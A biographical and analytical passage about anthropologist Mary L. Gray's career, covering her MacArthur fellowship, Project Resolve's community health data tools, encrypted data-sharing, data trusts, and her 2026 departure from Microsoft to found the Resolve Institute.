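Gray's connection with Harvard's Berkman Center goes back at least to February 2010, when she gave a talk there about rural queer youth while still working full-time at Indiana. She became a fellow for the 2015–16 academic year. The centre announced that she would hold a series of summits with workers, researchers, entrepreneurs and people who build things to work out how to make online labour, from editing to home healthcare booked through a platform, fairer to workers. She gave a talk there on the same subject in November 2015.

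By 2020 she had become a faculty associate of the centre, which had added "Klein" to its name in 2016. Most fellows work in Cambridge alongside the centre's staff, but faculty associates take part from their own institutions all over the world, and the title does not make Gray a Harvard professor.

On 21 February 2020, California Governor Gavin Newsom named Gray to a new Council of Economic Advisors. The council would advise him and the state's finance director, and strengthen the administration's ties with academic researchers, according to the Office of the Governor's *Governor Gavin Newsom Announces Council of Economic Advisors* (2020). Less than a year earlier, Gray had complained that economists had too much control over the debate about work. The governor's office still listed her as a member in May 2026.

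### The MacArthur Fellowship

On 6 October 2020, the MacArthur Foundation announced that Gray was one of its 21 new fellows. Each would receive $625,000 over five years to spend as they pleased, the Associated Press (2020) reported in *21 MacArthur fellows awarded $625K in 'genius grants'*. People cannot apply for the fellowship. A changing group of anonymous nominators proposes candidates, and a committee chooses the fellows.

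The director of the programme asked Gray for a meeting about an anthropologist the foundation was considering. "I was kind of put out and kind of envious," she told Siering, but she wanted to be a good citizen, so she scheduled it. When the call came, she learned that she was the anthropologist and started "swearing like a sailor".

The MacArthur Foundation praised her for showing how technology affects people its makers don't usually consider. The foundation called *Out in the Country* groundbreaking and noted that *Ghost Work* makes ten technical and policy recommendations for platforms that would serve workers better.

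In her statement for the award, Gray wrote that technologies "cannot replace our humanness" and can only "amplify and stifle what and who comes to matter." Technology does not inherently define people or determine what they will do, because people decide what to build and what to abandon.

This is a sensible reply to the idea that technology develops by itself and society must adapt, and it fits her research. Crowdwork platforms hide workers from each other because someone designed them that way. But the statement is not much use as a prediction, because software could take over a translator's whole job without replacing anyone's "humanness", and the translator would still need another income. It also makes the choices sound more widely shared than they are. As Gray knew, most of the people she interviewed were not among the "we" who design and abandon technologies.

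Gray told NBC News that some academics had seen her research on queer and other underrepresented communities as a "marginal topic". Gay Sonoma republished the interview as *3 LGBTQ Trailblazers Among 2020 MacArthur 'Genius Grant' Winners* (2020). She said of the award, "This is for every queer kid out there."

Gray hadn't quite decided what to do with the money, but expected to spend it on her work with the Pandemic Response Network, a North Carolina group with ties to Duke University. Since March 2020, she had been working with the group on tools for community health workers, who help people get medical care and other support where they live. Early in the pandemic, many technology companies wanted to build phone apps to warn people who had been near someone infected. Gray thought it was wrong to start by asking how to protect healthy people from sick ones, when the sick needed someone who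 spoke their language and could help them get groceries and childcare.

Gray was also angry about the demand for data during the pandemic. In a 2020 conversation with the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom, another of that year's MacArthur fellows, she objected to the belief that "you can just divorce data from people" (Berkman Klein Center, *Two Geniuses Walk into a Zoom*). She had made much the same complaint about Facebook in 2014. She was now helping to build an alternative with partners that included Black churches in Durham, and the work later grew into Project Resolve.

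## Project Resolve and the departure from Microsoft, 2020 to 2026

In March 2020, Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, launched a bilingual programme to monitor people for COVID-19 symptoms. More than 90% of enrollees were white, its team recalled in an article listed on Microsoft Research's *News & features*. The team sought help from the non-profit design studio IDEO.org and came to argue for funding Black and Latinx community institutions. Project Resolve grew out of Gray's work with community health workers at the Duke-linked Pandemic Response Network.

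### A stack of paper

Microsoft Research formed a team of social researchers, designers and engineers to work with community organisations, mostly small non-profits that gave out food boxes, helped people find housing and later ran vaccine clinics. Katherine Lou, a researcher on the team, described the early work in *(How to) build technology for societal resilience* (2021). The team held nearly 30 interviews and design sessions with 14 organisations. The health workers, who were used to hearing "here, use this software," were astonished that anyone had asked them.

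Lou gave the example of a vaccine clinic. Health workers filled in paper forms during the day and typed them into a state website at night, often at home. They could not see the data after entering it, so the organisation's only record was the paper forms. If it later wanted to show a funder whom it had reached, it had to go back through them.

Housing, food and work affect whether someone recovers, but hospital records often leave them out. An early version of Microsoft Research's *Project Resolve* page quotes a community health worker on what a hospital learns about a patient if "your labs look fine and you're ready to lose your house".

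### The Healthy Community Hub

Microsoft worked with four North Carolina organisations on a shared tool called the Healthy Community Hub, which Microsoft's engineers built. The organisations were Curamericas Global, Eagle Market Streets Development Corporation, the Institute for Preventive Healthcare and Advocacy, and Together for Resilient Youth. Health workers could open a file for each client, tag it by medical condition or social need, design their own forms for recording services, and assign follow-up visits to specialists. A dashboard showed which requests were still open.

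Ordinary customer-management software is organised around individual customers and their accounts. Community health workers help people one at a time, for example when someone is about to be evicted, but they also run events for hundreds of people. The team designed its software for both kinds of work.

When data.org, a non-profit that promotes the use of data for social good, published *Project Resolve and the Healthy Community Hub Deploy Data Science that Works*, 42 staff were using the Hub and had created more than 1,883 records, or about 45 each. These figures don't show whether clients got better care or the organisations won more funding. The team next wanted people to spend more time using the Hub, an odd target for a project meant to free health workers from administration.

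The health workers wanted to print records because they spent their days on house calls, and the engineers couldn't understand why printing was a priority. "There's no muscle in tech for doing this work," Gray said. She was surprised at how hard it was to get engineers to start from the solutions people already had. The argument over printing suggests that the people writing the code still had a lot of influence, although Lou had said that the organisations led and owned the software as much as possible.

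Andrew Herrera of Curamericas Global raised another problem, which is that an organisation can lose a grant-funded data tool when the grant ends. Owning the data helps, but somebody still has to pay for the servers and fix the bugs. Lou pointed out that many of the organisations had no IT department, so making the code free would not be enough. The team hoped to form a coalition, borrowing ideas from co-operatives, but Lou admitted that "we're still trying to figure it out."

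The Hub's later history is unclear. Microsoft's current project description doesn't mention it, and Microsoft Research lists the leaders of all four organisations as past contributors to Project Resolve.

### The "banality of scale"

Gray was also turning the North Carolina work into a broader argument about AI. She gave a talk called "The Banality of Scale" in a series announced in *Just Infrastructures* (University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, 2021). In December 2021 she gave a keynote with the same main title at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The title recalls "the banality of evil", Hannah Arendt's phrase for how people do terrible things without stopping to think, though the keynote's abstract doesn't mention Arendt.

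In the abstract of *The Banality of Scale*, Gray argued that machine learning puts the efficiency of very large datasets ahead of fair and inclusive sampling. Developers then dismiss the people missing from the data as inevitable "data gaps". Researchers have responded by measuring bias in the resulting systems, which she said distracts them from collecting data with communities rather than for them. Her example was an eight-month study of organisations that served Black and Latino people in North Carolina and already held some of the missing information. She wanted to equip these organisations to collect more and to decide what to share, which she called "data power-sharing". She also drew on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied how children learn through other people, to argue that researchers should observe social interactions that computers can't easily measure.

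She has a point about measurement. A bias audit typically compares a system's error rates for different groups. If a test set of 1,000 patients includes only ten from some group, a single extra mistake raises that group's error rate by ten percentage points, so the audit is a poor measure of how well the system works for them. It also can't measure how well the system would work for people who never reached the hospital. But collecting better data doesn't replace measuring bias, because someone would still have to measure whether the community's data had improved the system. The Hub's 1,883 records were far too few to train a large AI model, though they might have been enough to test whether one makes serious mistakes about the people in them.

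The project's partners also want it to expand. Stephanie Swepson Twitty, who runs Eagle Market Streets, hoped others would copy the model across the state and the nation. Gray's objection is probably to growth that ignores people who are expensive to include.

In September 2022 Gray went to the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio residency to finish a chapter of a book based on this argument, with Project Resolve as its example. The foundation listed the book's working title as "Banality of Scale: When Big Tech, Computer Science, and Human Rights Collide" and said it was the basis for a series of trainings for technologists. Gray hasn't published the book yet.

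### What AI systems can't reach

In *Status Update*, a June 2026 post on the Social Media Collective blog, Gray described the problem in terms of lived experience. She wrote that community organisations hold knowledge that today's AI systems "can't access or effectively represent", and that these groups lack secure infrastructure for governing their data and expertise together, on their own terms.

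The claim about access is plainly right. No one has trained an AI model on a stack of forms in an office in Durham, and the organisation may have good reasons to keep it that way. The claim about representation is harder to judge. Current models can read messy notes and transcribe conversations in many languages, so more of what health workers know could now go into a usable record than in 2020. But according to the early project page, some key insights came from brief moments of connection that nobody can log as data, and if that is right, a better database won't capture them.

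Gray also criticised computer scientists for picturing a single user at a screen. In *Mary L. Gray Wants To Create Tech To Serve Groups, Not Just Individuals*, a sponsored magazine feature, she called the assumption of an "end user" the limit of current approaches to machine learning. A health worker's knowledge often concerns a family or a neighbourhood, and several organisations may each hold part of it.

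### How an encrypted space works

The current design is meant to let such organisations share records without handing them to a technology company. Most shared documents and databases sit on a server whose operator can read them. A hacker, a court order or a dishonest employee can therefore expose everything. On 11 June 2026, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab released Encrypted Spaces, software that works differently and that it had developed with Microsoft's cryptographers and independent researchers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Applied Social Media Lab Launches Encrypted Spaces* (2026).

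An encrypted space is a shared database that only its members can read. Suppose a health worker adds a follow-up visit to a client's file:

1. The worker's device encrypts the entry and sends it to the server, which stores it without being able to read it.
2. The change goes into a log that can be added to but not rewritten.
3. When a colleague opens the file, the colleague's device checks a mathematical proof that the server's answer matches the log. If the server has altered an entry, the check fails.
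4. The colleague's device decrypts the file.

The member list and the rules about who may see what are part of the same protected database, so the server can't quietly add a member. When someone leaves, the software changes the keys so that they can't read anything added afterwards, but they keep whatever they have already copied.

The company running the server therefore stores only encrypted data, and the members hold the keys. Microsoft Research's *Encrypted Spaces* describes the aim as collaboration "without requiring a single trusted data custodian". This arrangement would protect the organisations from Microsoft as well as from hackers.

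The developers released a set of building blocks for programmers, so someone still has to build an app that a health worker would want to use. Gizmodo's *Signal Veterans Want to Encrypt Slack, Google Docs and Basically Every Other* (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matt Green comparing them to the protocol behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. Microsoft says the two teams are exploring the connection with Project Resolve, and doesn't report that any community organisation keeps its records this way.

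Project Resolve is in a pilot phase in several parts of the United States, according to *Community Data and Technology* by Health Leads, a non-profit founded in 1996 that connects people with food, housing and other help. Health Leads wants the project to produce an AI-enabled platform that local organisations own and run. In its March 2026 webinar, *Where Are We With AI*, it was still inviting Chicago-area groups to an information session about helping to design such a platform.

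### Who decides what outsiders may use

Encryption can enforce a group's decision about sharing data only after the group has made it. The current version of Microsoft Research's *Project Resolve* page promises "community-governed data infrastructures" but gives no procedure for approving a request from a researcher or an AI company. It does not specify who votes, how large a majority is needed, or whether one organisation can withdraw its records after the others have agreed to share. Health Leads says the organisations are jointly designing how they want to share and govern data, so the pilots are presumably meant to produce these rules.

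For now, to share records with a researcher, a group using an encrypted space could make the researcher a member or have a member export some of the records. Either way, the researcher gets a readable copy. It would often be better to let the researcher ask, for example, how many clients missed an appointment for lack of transport, and receive only the total. Microsoft lists privacy-preserving queries and finer access rules as ongoing and future work.

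AI makes this harder because a model normally needs readable text. An organisation that wanted an AI system to summarise its case notes would have to send them to the company running the model, or run a model on its own machines. Few groups without an IT department could run their own model.

A data trust is one way to organise the decisions. *Data Institutions*, an overview of organisations that manage data for others, identifies its key feature as a legal fiduciary structure, meaning that trustees have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people the trust serves. A researcher would apply to the trustees for a particular use, and they could refuse it or attach conditions. The trustees don't need to hold a readable copy of the data, so it could stay in an encrypted space while they decide how it may be used.

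Project Resolve is "advancing data trusts" for patient groups, according to Gray's 2026 speaker biography for DIA, an association of people who work in drug development. This wording doesn't establish that a trust exists yet. Others are trying the same idea. MIT Solve's *The Light Collective Data Trust* describes a pilot for people with genetic mutations who meet on social media and who had no access to the data they produced.

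Gray's main partner among patient groups is flok, a non-profit for people with inherited metabolic disorders such as phenylketonuria (PKU), in which the body can't properly break down part of the protein in food. Its app helps people manage their daily care and contribute to research. In Rare Revolution Magazine, flok called lack of data "a key barrier" to research on these disorders.

In June 2026, Gray and flok's founder, Sarah Chamberlin, were on a DIA panel about why the usual approach to consent and to removing names from data hinders trust and innovation. If only one teenager in a county has a rare disease, deleting the name hides very little. People who sign a consent form once also can't foresee every later use of their data, such as training an AI model. Letting patients keep control of their data as a group could help with both problems, but only if they have time to consider the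 requests.

It is harder to say who counts as the community. Patients and their families use flok, so they could govern data about themselves, but the North Carolina organisations would govern data about their clients. A woman who goes to a non-profit for a food box may trust it more than she trusts Microsoft, but that doesn't give her a say in what happens to her file. Public descriptions of Project Resolve list consent among its principles but don't explain what a client could do if she disagreed with the organisation.

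Agreement between organisations is slow too. The *ReCode Report* (2022), by Health Leads, data.org and two other groups, concluded from talking to community partners that they needed a common language, a shared vision and trust. Even to pool housing records, organisations must agree on whether a family sleeping on a relative's sofa is homeless. Project Resolve tries to address this by having organisations design the system together from the start. Health Leads has some experience of this, having moved ownership of data about local services to communities in New Jersey under a shared governance model, according to its *Community Referral Networks*. However, data about local services, such as lists of food banks, is much less sensitive than health records.

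Funders still have power over the organisations. A state agency can require an organisation to use its website, and the health worker may then have to enter everything twice. Better records could help the organisations argue for money, as Lou hoped, but they could also let funders measure and divide up the work, as the nurses studied by Star and Bowker had feared. Controlling what leaves the database gives an organisation some protection, but probably not much against a funder it can't afford to lose.

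### Leaving Microsoft

On 23 June 2026, Gray announced that she would leave Microsoft Research on 1 July "to launch a new initiative". She described the initiative as a continuation of five years' work on community data, and invited community organisers, social impact investors, policymakers and researchers to get in touch.

The announcement listed four partners: Health Leads, flok, the Encrypted Spaces Foundation and Microsoft Research's Catalyst Lab. Gray also kept a connection to Microsoft as a senior fellow of its AI Economy Institute. She remained programme chair of the Computing Research Association's Trustworthy AI Research Fellowship, which began with a grant from Microsoft.

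The new initiative is the Resolve Institute, which the Berkman Klein Center describes as an independent research organisation supporting "community-driven AI innovation". Gray founded it and remains Project Resolve's principal investigator. In late 2026 she was also a visiting research affiliate at MIT, a faculty associate at Berkman Klein, and a faculty member in Indiana University's Luddy School.

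Neither Gray's announcement nor the Berkman Klein biography names a funder for the institute, so its independence is hard to judge. The institute works with a Microsoft laboratory, but that doesn't necessarily mean Microsoft funds it. The institute doesn't appear to have published any results by early December 2026, five months after Gray left Microsoft.
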